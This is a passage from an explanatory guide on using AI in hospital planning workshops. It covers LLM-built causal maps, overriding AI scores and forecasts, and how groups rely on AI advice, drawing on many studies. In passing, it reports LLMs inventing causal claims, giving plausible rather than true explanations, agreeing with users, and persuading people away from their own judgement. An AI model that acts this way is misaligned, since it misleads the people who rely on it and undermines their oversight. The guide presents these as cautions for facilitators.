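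Rewriting improved the quality of the ideas but made them more alike, and people felt less ownership of them. Suggestions and questions also improved quality, without either drawback, and questions seem to have increased variety. Maier and colleagues confirmed the findings in a second experiment with 640 people working on product ideas.

The LLM that rewrote ideas started with ones people had already come up with, so thinking alone first is not enough to preserve variety if everyone then gives their idea to the same AI to improve. A nurse who has written "volunteer drivers" might instead ask the AI for three questions about the proposal and no suggested wording. The questions might be about who would insure the drivers or how a patient would book one, and the nurse would write the answers.

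The rest of the case for working alone first is mostly indirect. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* draws on earlier research on group problem-solving to argue that groups need to protect a pool of independent ideas from early agreement. One way is to divide people into subgroups that have little contact with one another.

### How an LLM builds a causal map

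A causal loop diagram is a causal map whose arrows carry signs and can form loops. A plus sign means two things rise and fall together, and a minus sign means one falls as the other rises. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) describes drawing such a diagram from text as a demanding task, because the LLM has to recognise causal language, get the signs right and keep track of the loops while following a strict output format.

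*The Agentic Leash* (2026) describes one procedure for turning a text into a map. The LLM lists the nouns and noun phrases in the text and reduces them to a set of factors. It then pairs every factor with every other and looks for a verb in the text that links them, such as "causes" or "prevents". Each link becomes an arrow whose sign and strength depend on the verb, and the LLM quotes the passage as its reason. Twelve factors allow 12 × 11 = 132 possible arrows, so a program that checks them all considers many more links than a person would.

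In one example, a person mapped an article using four factors and five arrows. The LLM's map of the same article included all four factors the person thought important, but also others the person had chosen to leave out.

When the researchers ran a map of the article as a simulation, it settled into a repeating cycle that the article never mentioned but, they thought, implied. This can be a real discovery, but it also means a map can contain claims that nobody has made. For example, a booking clerk at the hospital writes that the clinic overbooks because so many patients miss appointments, and a patient complains of a two-hour wait in an overbooked clinic. If the AI adds an arrow from long waits back to missed appointments, the map shows overbooking making the original problem worse, which neither the clerk nor the patient said.

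### Checking each arrow

White and Barbrook-Johnson warn that invented causal statements may appear among the real ones, and that an LLM asked to justify an answer may give an acceptable explanation instead of the true one. The facilitator therefore needs a quotation to look up, as with themes. For each arrow, they ask which statement supports it, who disputes it and what is missing.

| Arrow | Supporting statement | Who disputes it | What is missing |
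|---|---|---|---|
| More missed appointments, more overbooking | A clerk: "We double-book because so many don't turn up" | Nobody | Which clinics do this |
| More overbooking, longer waits | A patient: "Two of us had the same slot and I waited two hours" | A doctor, who says the queue is short when several patients stay away | Waiting times on overbooked days |
| Longer waits, more missed appointments | None | A nurse, who thinks people who feel ill come anyway | The views of patients who stopped coming |

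Here no evidence supports the arrow that completes the loop. The facilitator can draw it as a dotted line until someone has asked the patients who stopped coming. Deleting it would be a mistake because it might be right, and the group needs to know whether overbooking drives patients away before it funds more overbooking.

A genuine quotation shows only that someone believes the link exists. For example, the patient may actually have waited two hours because a doctor was off sick. Disputes should therefore also be on the map, with the names of the people who can explain them.

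Missing causes are harder to find. White and Barbrook-Johnson recommend running the same prompt several times in new chats, because the list of causes and effects varies between runs. They also recommend keeping the logs as a record. They worked with one document at a time and converted it to plain text, which on several occasions doubled the number of cause-and-effect pairs GPT-4o found. Today's models are probably less sensitive to file formats. Repeated runs will not reveal a cause that is not in the text, so the group also needs a map it drew itself.

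### From people's words to a working model

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) use an LLM to turn people's description of a problem into a computer simulation. The LLM first identifies the parts of a model, such as the decisions people can make, the outcomes they want and the things they cannot predict. It then suggests the perspectives of different stakeholders, combines the ones the researchers select into one model, and writes the program. People check each of the first three steps against a list covering the model's purpose, parts, processes and perspectives, and then test the program.

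Pei and colleagues tried this on two hypothetical problems, one about lake pollution and one about an electricity market, and got acceptable models after a few rounds of correction. But they already had a full description of each problem to check the models against, which people in a workshop who are still arguing about their problem don't have. The lake problem is also a standard example, so the LLM may well have seen it in training.

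The researchers used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant partly because the "Thinking" version consistently added components that the description did not mention. Stronger reasoning therefore does not always produce a map closer to what people said. The test also allowed extra components as long as they did not contradict the description.

Pei and colleagues want the LLM to use its general knowledge to fill gaps in a brief description, whereas White and Barbrook-Johnson avoid asking for extra factors because these come from outside the document and may carry prejudices from the training data. A workshop can include the AI's additions if it keeps them separate from the source material, for example by drawing arrows from the comments in black and the AI's own suggestions in green. The AI's list of perspectives also needs to be marked as its own suggestions. It might include patients, clinicians and managers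 but leave out a daughter who has to take a day off work to drive her father to the clinic.

Yearworth intends the preliminary maps of causes for an online platform that would also draw on an LLM's general knowledge of the problem and help participants run the process themselves. One aim is to involve larger groups, because *Problem structuring methods for large group interventions* (Shaw, Westcombe and colleagues, 2004) reports that these methods have typically served groups of fewer than 20. Yearworth also suggests that the platform could arbitrate between participants and moderate their behaviour, to keep the process rational and fair. This is still a proposal, with no results so far. A hospital that wanted to consult 500 staff might find it attractive, but somebody would still need to check the arrows on the maps, as the facilitator does in a small workshop.

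### What practitioners advise

In a working paper on AI in co-creation workshops, Barna recommends using AI mainly before a session, to help with research and the agenda, and afterwards, to help with synthesis and documentation. Its role during the session should stay limited because it can disrupt the group's rhythm and attention and weaken people's sense that the result is theirs. Barna also advises facilitators to disclose what AI contributed, keep generating ideas separate from choosing between them, treat AI clusters as suggestions, and attach a short human reason to each decision.

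The advice is based on ten interviews with service and social designers, an exploratory questionnaire and Barna's own trials. These are reasonable evidence of what worries practitioners, but they do not show that workshops run this way make better decisions. The Procter & Gamble pairs who used AI throughout their task reported more enthusiasm than pairs without it, but two people sharing a screen may find a chatbot less disruptive than 12 people in a room would.

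In *Designing Support for Human-AI Idea Selection* (2025), Young-Ng, Zhu and colleagues had 12 people brainstorm with an AI collaborator based on GPT-3.5. Most wanted the AI to be fairly passive in choosing ideas and people to control the final selection, but they saw a use for AI in earlier work such as combining similar ideas. One said that picking an AI's idea made them more confident, as if they were agreeing with the AI. Disclosing that an idea came from AI may therefore raise its standing with some people and lower it with others.

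Li (2026), writing for the Service Design Network, argues instead that participation often gives people little influence because designers ask them for ideas when they should ask for their judgement, and that AI could help shift the balance towards judgement. A patient who contributes three sticky notes and never sees them again has had little say. But the Procter & Gamble results suggest that people judge ideas less well when AI helped to produce them. If so, handing idea generation to AI could also weaken people's judgement.

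### A 90-minute agenda

The hospital's facilitator could use the following agenda to produce the 40 proposals. The group has already agreed its objectives, and it will choose the five proposals at a separate meeting. All the AI output is printed before the session, so nobody has to wait for a chatbot.

| Minutes | What people do | AI output they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Hear the question and learn when AI output will appear | None |
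| 5–15 | Write alone: one sentence on what the problem is, and four ideas | None |
| 15–35 | Share these in three groups of four, and draw a causal map in each group | None |
| 35–50 | Compare the AI's map with their own; each group checks six of its arrows | The nine themes, and a map of 18 arrows with quotations |
| 50–60 | Write further ideas alone | A sheet of questions |
| 60–75 | Keep, change or reject the AI's ideas | Twenty proposals, labelled as the AI's |
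| 75–90 | Merge duplicates and write a one-sentence reason for each proposal | None |

Each of the three groups should include a mix of clerks, clinicians and patients, and the groups should not see one another's maps until minute 35. Each group has six arrows and two and a half minutes per arrow, which is enough time to read a quotation and ask who disagrees. A bigger map would need another session.

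The question sheet is a weaker version of what Maier and colleagues tested, because their LLM responded to each person's idea. Questions such as "What would help someone who works night shifts?" may still prompt ideas without supplying them. The AI's own proposals come late because they are the most likely of its outputs to replace people's thinking.

Suppose twelve people start with four ideas each, or 48 in total, and 30 are left after the group adds its later ideas and merges duplicates. If the group also keeps ten of the AI's ideas, it has 40, and each person has three or four reasons to write. If nobody can write a reason for a proposal, it probably should not go forward, whoever suggested it.

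If the session runs late, the facilitator should skip the AI's proposals, which people can read afterwards, and keep the ten minutes of silent writing, even though nothing seems to be happening during it.

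## Deciding when to overrule an AI score or forecast

The AI has now scored each of the hospital's 40 proposals. Some scores are bound to be wrong, and people will want to change the ones they doubt, so the group has to decide which doubts to act on.

### When overriding raises accuracy

The arithmetic is simplest for yes-or-no recommendations. Suppose the AI recommends every proposal that it forecasts will prevent at least 50 missed appointments a year, rejects the rest, and is right about 32 of the 40. With only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. Let *A* be the share of recommendations that are right, *o* the share that people overrule, and *q* the share of those overrides that are right. People correct a share *oq* of all the recommendations and spoil a share *o*(1 − *q*), so accuracy becomes:

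*A* + *oq* − *o*(1 − *q*) = *A* + *o*(2*q* − 1)

The last term is positive only if *q* is above one half. The table shows what happens if the team overturns 10 of the 40 recommendations (*o* = 0.25).

| Right overrides out of 10 | *q* | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the average if people choose at random) | 0.2 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 90% |

Getting more than half of one's overrides right is harder than it sounds, because only one recommendation in five is wrong. Before anyone examines a recommendation, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is right. To be right more than half the time, a person who overrides the AI needs a reason for doubt that is more than four times as likely to come up when a recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the reason would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

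The same people can therefore improve accuracy with a mediocre AI but reduce it with a good one. The team that got 7 of its 10 overrides right caught 7 of the AI's 8 errors and rejected 3 of its 32 good recommendations. If it caught the same proportion of errors and rejected the same proportion of good recommendations from an AI that was right 95% of the time, accuracy would fall to about 90%, because there would be fewer errors to catch and more good recommendations to reject.

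In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* uses the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means making something worse by trying to improve it, to describe people overriding good AI systems. The article argues that they do this mainly because they feel responsible for the decision and want to contribute. Overconfidence probably matters too. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated how precise their own information was.

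### People with AI against the better of the two

Many experiments have measured how well people perform alone, how well an AI performs alone, and how well people perform with the AI's help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples.

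| Performance of people with AI | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | 0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

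So AI usually helped people, but where the AI was better at the task than they were, it would have done better without them. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 73%. By the formula above, if they overrode a fifth of the AI's answers, only 40% of those overrides were right. In the same experiment, people also classified pictures of birds. The AI again got 73% right alone, while people got 81% alone and 90% with its help.

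Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This is plausible, but part of the pattern arises because a stronger AI leaves fewer errors for people to correct.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but generative AI has not done better so far. In an October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and people checked their work on 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. It would take many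 errors to reverse the result, though, and it agrees with the earlier analysis.

The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, because experiments that split the work may differ in other ways too. But the finding fits the hospital's situation better than the overall average does. In the hotel and bird tasks, people worked from the same reviews and pictures as the AI, whereas a booking clerk knows things about the clinics that aren't in the records. An override that draws on that knowledge is much more likely to be right.

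### Adjusting a forecast

People can change an AI's score by a little or a lot, as managers have long done with the sales forecasts that statistical software produces. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Managers' adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that managers were too optimistic.

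A likely reason for the difference in size is that managers made large changes when they knew something definite, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when the figure just looked off. The software was also much simpler than today's forecasting models, so managers may now have less to add. Still, the finding about small changes is easy to apply. If the finance manager wants to cut a forecast of 120 prevented appointments to 110 because 120 "feels high", the group should keep the original forecast and spend the time on something else.

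An adjustment makes a forecast more accurate only if the true figure is closer to the new number than to the old one. Suppose the group cuts a forecast of 120 to 40. The midpoint is 80, so the cut helps only if the true figure is below 80. If the true figure is 90, the group was right that 120 was too high but still made the forecast worse, because the error grew from 30 to 50.

### A judge who often disagreed with a formula

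Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell whether an override was right. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 first arrests. A judge decided whether to release each person on a signature alone or require a cash deposit. A formula used the person's age and criminal history to calculate risk scores and recommend one of the two options. The judge saw its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

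The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases. In many of these, the judge had not seen the recommendation and so was not overriding it, but seeing it raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points. When the two differed, the formula's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

Seeing the recommendation made no detectable difference to the judge's accuracy. The researchers counted two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature who then committed a new offence, and requiring cash from someone who would not have offended if released on a signature. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because those people were not released on a signature. But randomisation means that the share of people who would not offend if released on a signature should be the same with and without the recommendation. The judge either releases each of these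 people on a signature or requires cash, so if the share released on a signature without a new offence is two points higher with the recommendation, the share needlessly required to pay cash must be two points lower.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated bounds on how the formula would have performed alone. It would have demanded cash needlessly more often than the judge did, but its total errors were significantly worse only for non-white arrestees. The judge was clearly better overall only if a needless demand for cash counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offence. Below that, the data did not show which was better. These are interim results from one county and a fairly simple formula, although the researchers found that Llama 3, an LLM, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

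The hospital's errors may not be equally bad either. An override is worth making if *q* times the harm from the error it would correct is greater than (1 − *q*) times the harm from the error it would create. Suppose the director thinks that dropping a good proposal is three times as bad as funding a useless one. Funding a proposal that the AI rejected is then worthwhile if the chance that the AI is wrong is above 25%, while dropping one that it recommended is worthwhile only if that chance is above 75%. The rule that *q* must exceed one half applies only when the two errors are equally bad.

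Like the judge, the hospital will see only some of the outcomes. It can learn in a year or so whether the five funded proposals worked, but not whether the other 35 would have. So if it overrules the AI, it can later check a decision to fund a proposal, but probably not a decision to drop one.

### Harsh scores and the label "AI"

People may also be least likely to correct the errors that make a score too low. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece one piece of student work each, with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of its five answers were right. Some teachers received work with four right answers, for which a fair mark was 8, and others received work with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI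 had.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

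Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad because the teachers deferred more to the AI only when it was too harsh. Goulas and colleagues think that a harsh mark makes an AI seem competent. Their evidence is weak because they asked teachers about the source's ability only after the marking, and teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations.

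The label also mattered less than the teachers' general tendency to correct too little. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points from the fair mark. On average, then, teachers moved only about halfway to the fair mark, even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake and they had the right answer in front of them. Some may have had their own reasons for marking differently, such as rewarding effort, but anchoring on the 5 is a likely cause.

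The hospital's group will spend most of its time on the proposals the AI ranks highest. The facilitator should also ask what the AI might have missed about the lowest-ranked ones, because people may be less likely to challenge a score that is wrongly low than one that is wrongly high, and the hospital will never find out what it lost by rejecting a good proposal.

### Written reasons at MIT Solve

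The hospital's AI will probably give reasons along with its scores. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a spring 2024 test of how such reasons affect decisions at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social enterprises. The researchers randomly chose 48 of the 531 entries to the programme's competition on fair access to health care. They recruited 72 experts, who were MIT Solve staff and reviewers, and 156 community screeners, who were students and recent graduates. These people decided whether each proposal should advance to the next round, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes.

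A proposal had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's staff regarded three as objective: whether the proposal had reached the prototype stage, addressed the competition's question, and depended on technology. The other two, which they regarded as subjective, were whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation on each criterion, and the recommendation with a written rationale. Together the screeners made 3,002 decisions.

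Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. They passed 68% of proposals without AI, 62% with GPT-4's recommendations, and 57% with both its recommendations and rationales. The table breaks this down by GPT-4's recommendation.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed without AI | Change with recommendation alone | Change with rationale too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 proposals) | 78% | +10 points | +10 points |
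| Fail on an objective criterion (11) | 41% | −23 points | −20 points |
| Fail on a subjective criterion only (17) | 76% | −20 points | −32 points |

The rationale raised adherence by 12 points on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones. Experts and students responded similarly overall.

People moved towards whatever GPT-4 recommended, and the first row of the table shows that they became more generous when its recommendation was favourable. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* takes the 9 points as a sign that AI can make evaluation more rigorous, but the researchers had told GPT-4 to reject any entry that did not clearly meet the criterion and had set the pass mark so that it would reject more than half of all entries. A more lenient prompt would probably have made people more lenient.

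The advice seems to have been useful. Judges from MIT Solve separately rated all 48 proposals. On innovativeness, the proposals that people passed without AI scored 0.15 points higher than those they failed. The gap was 0.37 with recommendations alone and 0.31 when rationales were added. The rationales therefore made people follow GPT-4 more often without clearly improving their choices. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, and warn that rationales may lead people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential.

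The GPT-4 in this trial dates from April 2024. Today's models are far better and would probably make fewer mistakes about whether a prototype exists. They also write more convincingly, so there is little reason to expect their rationales to be less persuasive about quality.

Persuasion is most worrying on the subjective criteria because screeners have only their own judgement to check the AI against. They can search an application for a prototype that the AI's rationale lists as missing, but no fact in the application can disprove a rationale that the proposal isn't good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. MIT Solve asks people to make that decision because it wants their judgement, and a persuasive rationale replaces that judgement with the AI's. The organisation will not discover later that it was wrong to reject a proposal, because the rejected proposal never gets a chance to succeed.

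Every screener also got the same rationale, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. When 20 people judge a proposal independently, their individual quirks partly cancel out, but if they all read the same paragraph first, its slant affects all of their decisions.

Hiding the rationale would remove only part of this influence, because the recommendation alone lowered the pass rate on subjective criteria by 20 points. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, advice without reasons was as influential as advice with them.

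### Overruling on a fact the model lacked

These results suggest that people should overrule an AI forecast when they can name a fact the AI lacked that would change the forecast. They should write the fact down before they know the outcome, and score the override once they do.

If the AI is usually right, a general feeling of doubt rarely means that it is more likely to be wrong than right, because people also doubt many sound forecasts. A relevant fact missing from the AI's information can mean that, and so can an obvious mistake in the inputs, such as using the skin clinic's attendance figures in a forecast for the eye clinic.

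| What someone in the workshop objects | A fact the AI lacked? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "The bus to the eye clinic stopped in March, and your data end in February" | Yes | Change the forecast |
| "Clinics with two reminders also have evening hours" | Yes, if the AI was not told about opening hours | Change the forecast |
| "More people miss appointments in winter" | No, the booking records already show this | Keep the forecast |
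| "120 feels high" | No | Keep the forecast |
| "It would be unfair to patients who work nights" | No, this is about values | Keep the forecast and discuss fairness separately |

The mistake in the winter example is easy to make because the objection is true and relevant. The AI's forecast already allows for winter, so lowering it would count the winter twice. Before changing a number, somebody should find out what information went into it. With an LLM, the group can also supply the missing fact and ask for a new forecast. Neutral wording ("the bus stopped in March") is better than a complaint ("surely this is too high"), because LLMs tend to agree with their users.

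For each override, the group needs to record the AI's figure, its own figure, the fact behind the change, who supplied that fact, and the date on which someone will check the result. An entry might read: "Volunteer drivers, missed appointments prevented. AI 120, group 60. The last volunteer scheme lost half its drivers within three months, according to the transport desk. Check due next November." If the scheme is funded and prevents fewer than 90 missed appointments, the override was right, because the group's figure was closer than the AI's. Without a written entry, people will probably remember being more sceptical or more confident than they were.

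One objection to the rule is that, applied strictly, it would discard what experienced people know but cannot put into words. A nurse may correctly sense that a proposal will fail without being able to say why. The judge in Wisconsin could also respond to things that were not in the formula, without having to list them.

The hospital could let the nurse record a hunch, label it as one and put a number on it, while leaving the AI's forecast in place for now. If the nurse's hunches turn out to be right much more than half the time, the hospital should give them weight in future. It will need more than ten hunches to judge this, because someone who is only guessing will get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time.

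The rule is untested, because none of these experiments compared people who had to name a missing fact with people who could override freely. It may also make people too reluctant to override, since it is easier to say nothing than to write down a reason that could turn out to be wrong. That would be harmful if the AI's errors were common or serious. The risk seems reasonable for the hospital, where a bad override and a bad forecast do about equal harm.

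### When nobody will ever know the right answer

The formula is useless for a question such as whether overbooking is fair, because no outcome will show which answer was right.

It helps to separate outcomes that nobody has observed from questions that no outcome could settle. The hospital will not know what most of the rejected proposals would have done, but it could test some of them cheaply. If the group disagrees with the AI's assessment of a second text reminder, one clinic could try it for two months. That would cost much less than funding the reminder everywhere and settle the disagreement better than another hour of discussion.

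Whether overbooking is fair depends partly on how long different patients would wait, and people can overrule the AI's estimate of those waits under the same rule as any other forecast. The AI's view of how bad those waits are deserves no special weight, and people can reject it without naming a missing fact.

People's own judgements are not a fixed standard for checking an AI score. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, collected 7,938 ratings of early research ideas from 63 scientists in two waves, and found that their judgements drifted. If people rate a proposal differently a few weeks later, the group can learn very little about either the people or the AI from a small disagreement between them.

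The hospital could check this by asking members to rate the fairness of five proposals twice, two weeks apart, without looking at their earlier ratings or the AI's. If a member's own score typically moves by two points out of 10, a one-point difference from the AI isn't worth arguing over, but the group should discuss a five-point difference by comparing reasons. That discussion can include the AI's rationale if someone also asks the AI for the best case on the other side, so that people don't hear only one well-written argument.

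The group then decides by the method it agreed at the start, such as a vote. It writes down a reason that the people affected could understand and dispute, such as "We rejected overbooking because patients who come by two buses would wait longest", rather than "The AI gave it 3 out of 10 for fairness".

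## How group discussion changes reliance on AI

Most of the experiments above tested people one at a time, but the members of the hospital's workshop will judge the AI's scores together. In principle, this should help them catch errors. If each of the 12 members independently has a 20% chance of noticing that a score is wrong, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. The members also know different things, so a clerk may see an error that a doctor cannot.

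However, people in a group rarely check the score independently. Each may assume somebody else has checked it. Anyone who notices an error then has to say so, perhaps in front of a manager, and persuade people who have already agreed with one another.

In an early flight-simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as people flying alone to miss events that the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. A briefing at the start of the hospital's workshop might therefore help people resist a bad score, but it probably wouldn't help them notice that a theme about language is missing.

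### Groups that followed the AI more often

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people, all online workers in the United States. Each individual or group predicted whether each of six criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the defendant's record and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several US states have used. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the cases in the pool that the researchers drew from. Group members discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed.

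| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals was not statistically significant. Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, by 13 points when it was right and 15 points when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If an AI were right 90% of the time and groups behaved in the same way, following it more often would raise their accuracy by about 10 points (0.9 × 13 − 0.1 × 15). But this would not mean that discussion had helped them find the errors, since individuals followed right predictions 10 points more often than wrong ones, and groups only 8 points more often.

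Groups may have followed COMPAS more because they used it to settle disagreements. In the chat logs, one participant wrote "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". If each member would have followed COMPAS 60% of the time alone, as the individuals did overall, a group of three that goes with its majority would follow it 65% of the time. A pair that settles every disagreement in favour of COMPAS would follow it 84% of the time. With 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, the average would be 74%, and the actual figure was 73%. Breaking ties with the AI could therefore produce the whole increase without anyone changing their mind, though this does not prove that the groups used such a rule.

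Chiang and colleagues also report that groups were fairer by one measure. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. The gap shrank mostly because groups made better decisions about Black defendants, but groups also seem to have been slightly less accurate than individuals about white ones. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on two other measures, one of which was how they treated pairs of defendants whose records differed only by race.

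After learning the outcomes, participants divided the credit or blame on a pie chart. Group members gave COMPAS slightly more credit for right decisions than individuals did, but did not blame it significantly more for wrong ones. These results show no sign that groups use the AI to avoid blame, although the participants were anonymous online workers who, unlike the hospital's director, faced little accountability for their decisions.

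### Discussing before or after seeing the AI's answer

The groups in that experiment saw the AI's prediction before they had said anything. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues tested whether it helps to talk first. They gave master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of them, including the first nine. Everyone first wrote down their own answer. Some then worked alone with the chatbot, and others worked in teams of four. Each puzzle took three minutes in every condition.

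Some teams discussed the puzzle for a minute, agreed on an answer, and then had another minute with the chatbot's advice. The others saw the advice straight away and had two minutes to discuss it.

| Condition | Members' own answers, combined | After discussion alone | Final answer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion first | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| AI first | 58% | – | 79% |
| One person with AI | – | – | 69% |

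The teams that saw the AI first started 8 points ahead and finished 4 points ahead, a final lead of less than one puzzle per team. Natali and colleagues report six teams, though their error counts fit seven. Either way, the experiment is far too small to show which order is better. The teams that talked first were less likely to abandon a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one, but more likely to reject its good advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that these teams had become attached to their answer, but the teams also had only half as long to consider the advice.

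In the teams that talked first, discussion cut the total number of errors from 38 to 32. The chatbot's advice, with another minute of discussion, then cut it to 19. These figures support the AI more than they support discussion with peers, which the researchers call the most powerful way to improve performance. Teams also used four times as much labour as people working alone with the chatbot.

Teams in this experiment were misled by the AI less often than individuals were, but Chiang and colleagues' groups were misled more often. The most plausible reason is that one person can prove the answer to a logic puzzle to the others, whereas nobody in a chat room can prove that a defendant will not reoffend. If so, the hospital's workshop should be good at catching a comment about parking that the AI has filed under "staff", because anyone can show the mistake by reading the comment aloud. It should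 be worse at catching a bad forecast for volunteer drivers, unless somebody knows a relevant fact. The flight crews showed that a group can still miss an error it could have proved if nobody checks for it.

### Advice from several AIs

A group could also ask more than one AI. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how advice from several AIs affects people who decide alone. In their Japanese-language experiments, 348 online workers each judged 50 cases. Depending on their task, participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They gave their own answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

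People were 73.7% accurate on the income task with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, they were about 68% accurate with three and 64% with one. Three AIs did not significantly improve accuracy on the reoffending task, and five were not significantly better than one on any task.

The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from that of most of the three AIs.

| Task | Kept a right answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer: one AI dissented | Switched to a right answer: AIs unanimous | Switched to a right answer: one AI dissented |
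|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When all three AIs were wrong, most people who had been right gave up their answer. When one AI dissented, people resisted wrong advice much more, but they were also less willing to accept good advice. People still became more accurate after reading split advice from three AIs. When five AIs split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly, and people became less confident on two of the three tasks.

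In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, the AIs disagreed wherever their calculations happened to differ, probably on harder cases, rather than on cases chosen at random, so the dissent may not explain the whole difference. On the income task, people with three AIs felt less in charge of their decisions than people with one or five.

If the hospital's facilitator consults three LLMs about a proposal, the group should see the minority answer and its reasons, because averaging the answers would hide both. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who know different clinics, because the models may make the same mistake.

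### An AI that argues back

A devil's advocate argues against a position so that the group has to defend it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, used GPT-3.5 in this role. They put 350 people into 120 groups, again to predict reoffending. Each person made a prediction, saw a risk-scoring program's recommendation and discussed the case in a chat room. Each group then decided by majority.

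Some groups had no devil's advocate. In others, GPT-3.5 generated objections to either the program's recommendation or the majority's first opinion. It posted either three short criticisms at the start or replies to people throughout the discussion.

Only the version that argued with people about the program's recommendation significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is probably no more than about 7 percentage points. It only just reached statistical significance, in an experiment with four versions. Arguing against the majority had no detectable effect, but only 17 groups had the interactive version that did this, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

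The interactive devil's advocate also helped mainly with cases where the program was more reliable, which limits its use against serious AI errors. It helped less with cases involving Black defendants who had few earlier offences. The researchers had left such defendants out of the program's training data, and the program was right about only 37.5% of these cases in the experiment. An LLM can question a recommendation without having information about what is missing from the data behind it. Today's models would argue much better than GPT-3.5, but that could also make them better at talking a group out of a correct answer.

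People in the most accurate groups gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. The constant objections do not seem to have added much to their workload, but they made the discussion feel worse. A facilitator who judges a meeting by participants' satisfaction at the end might therefore drop the only version that worked.

### When the AI speaks for a junior member

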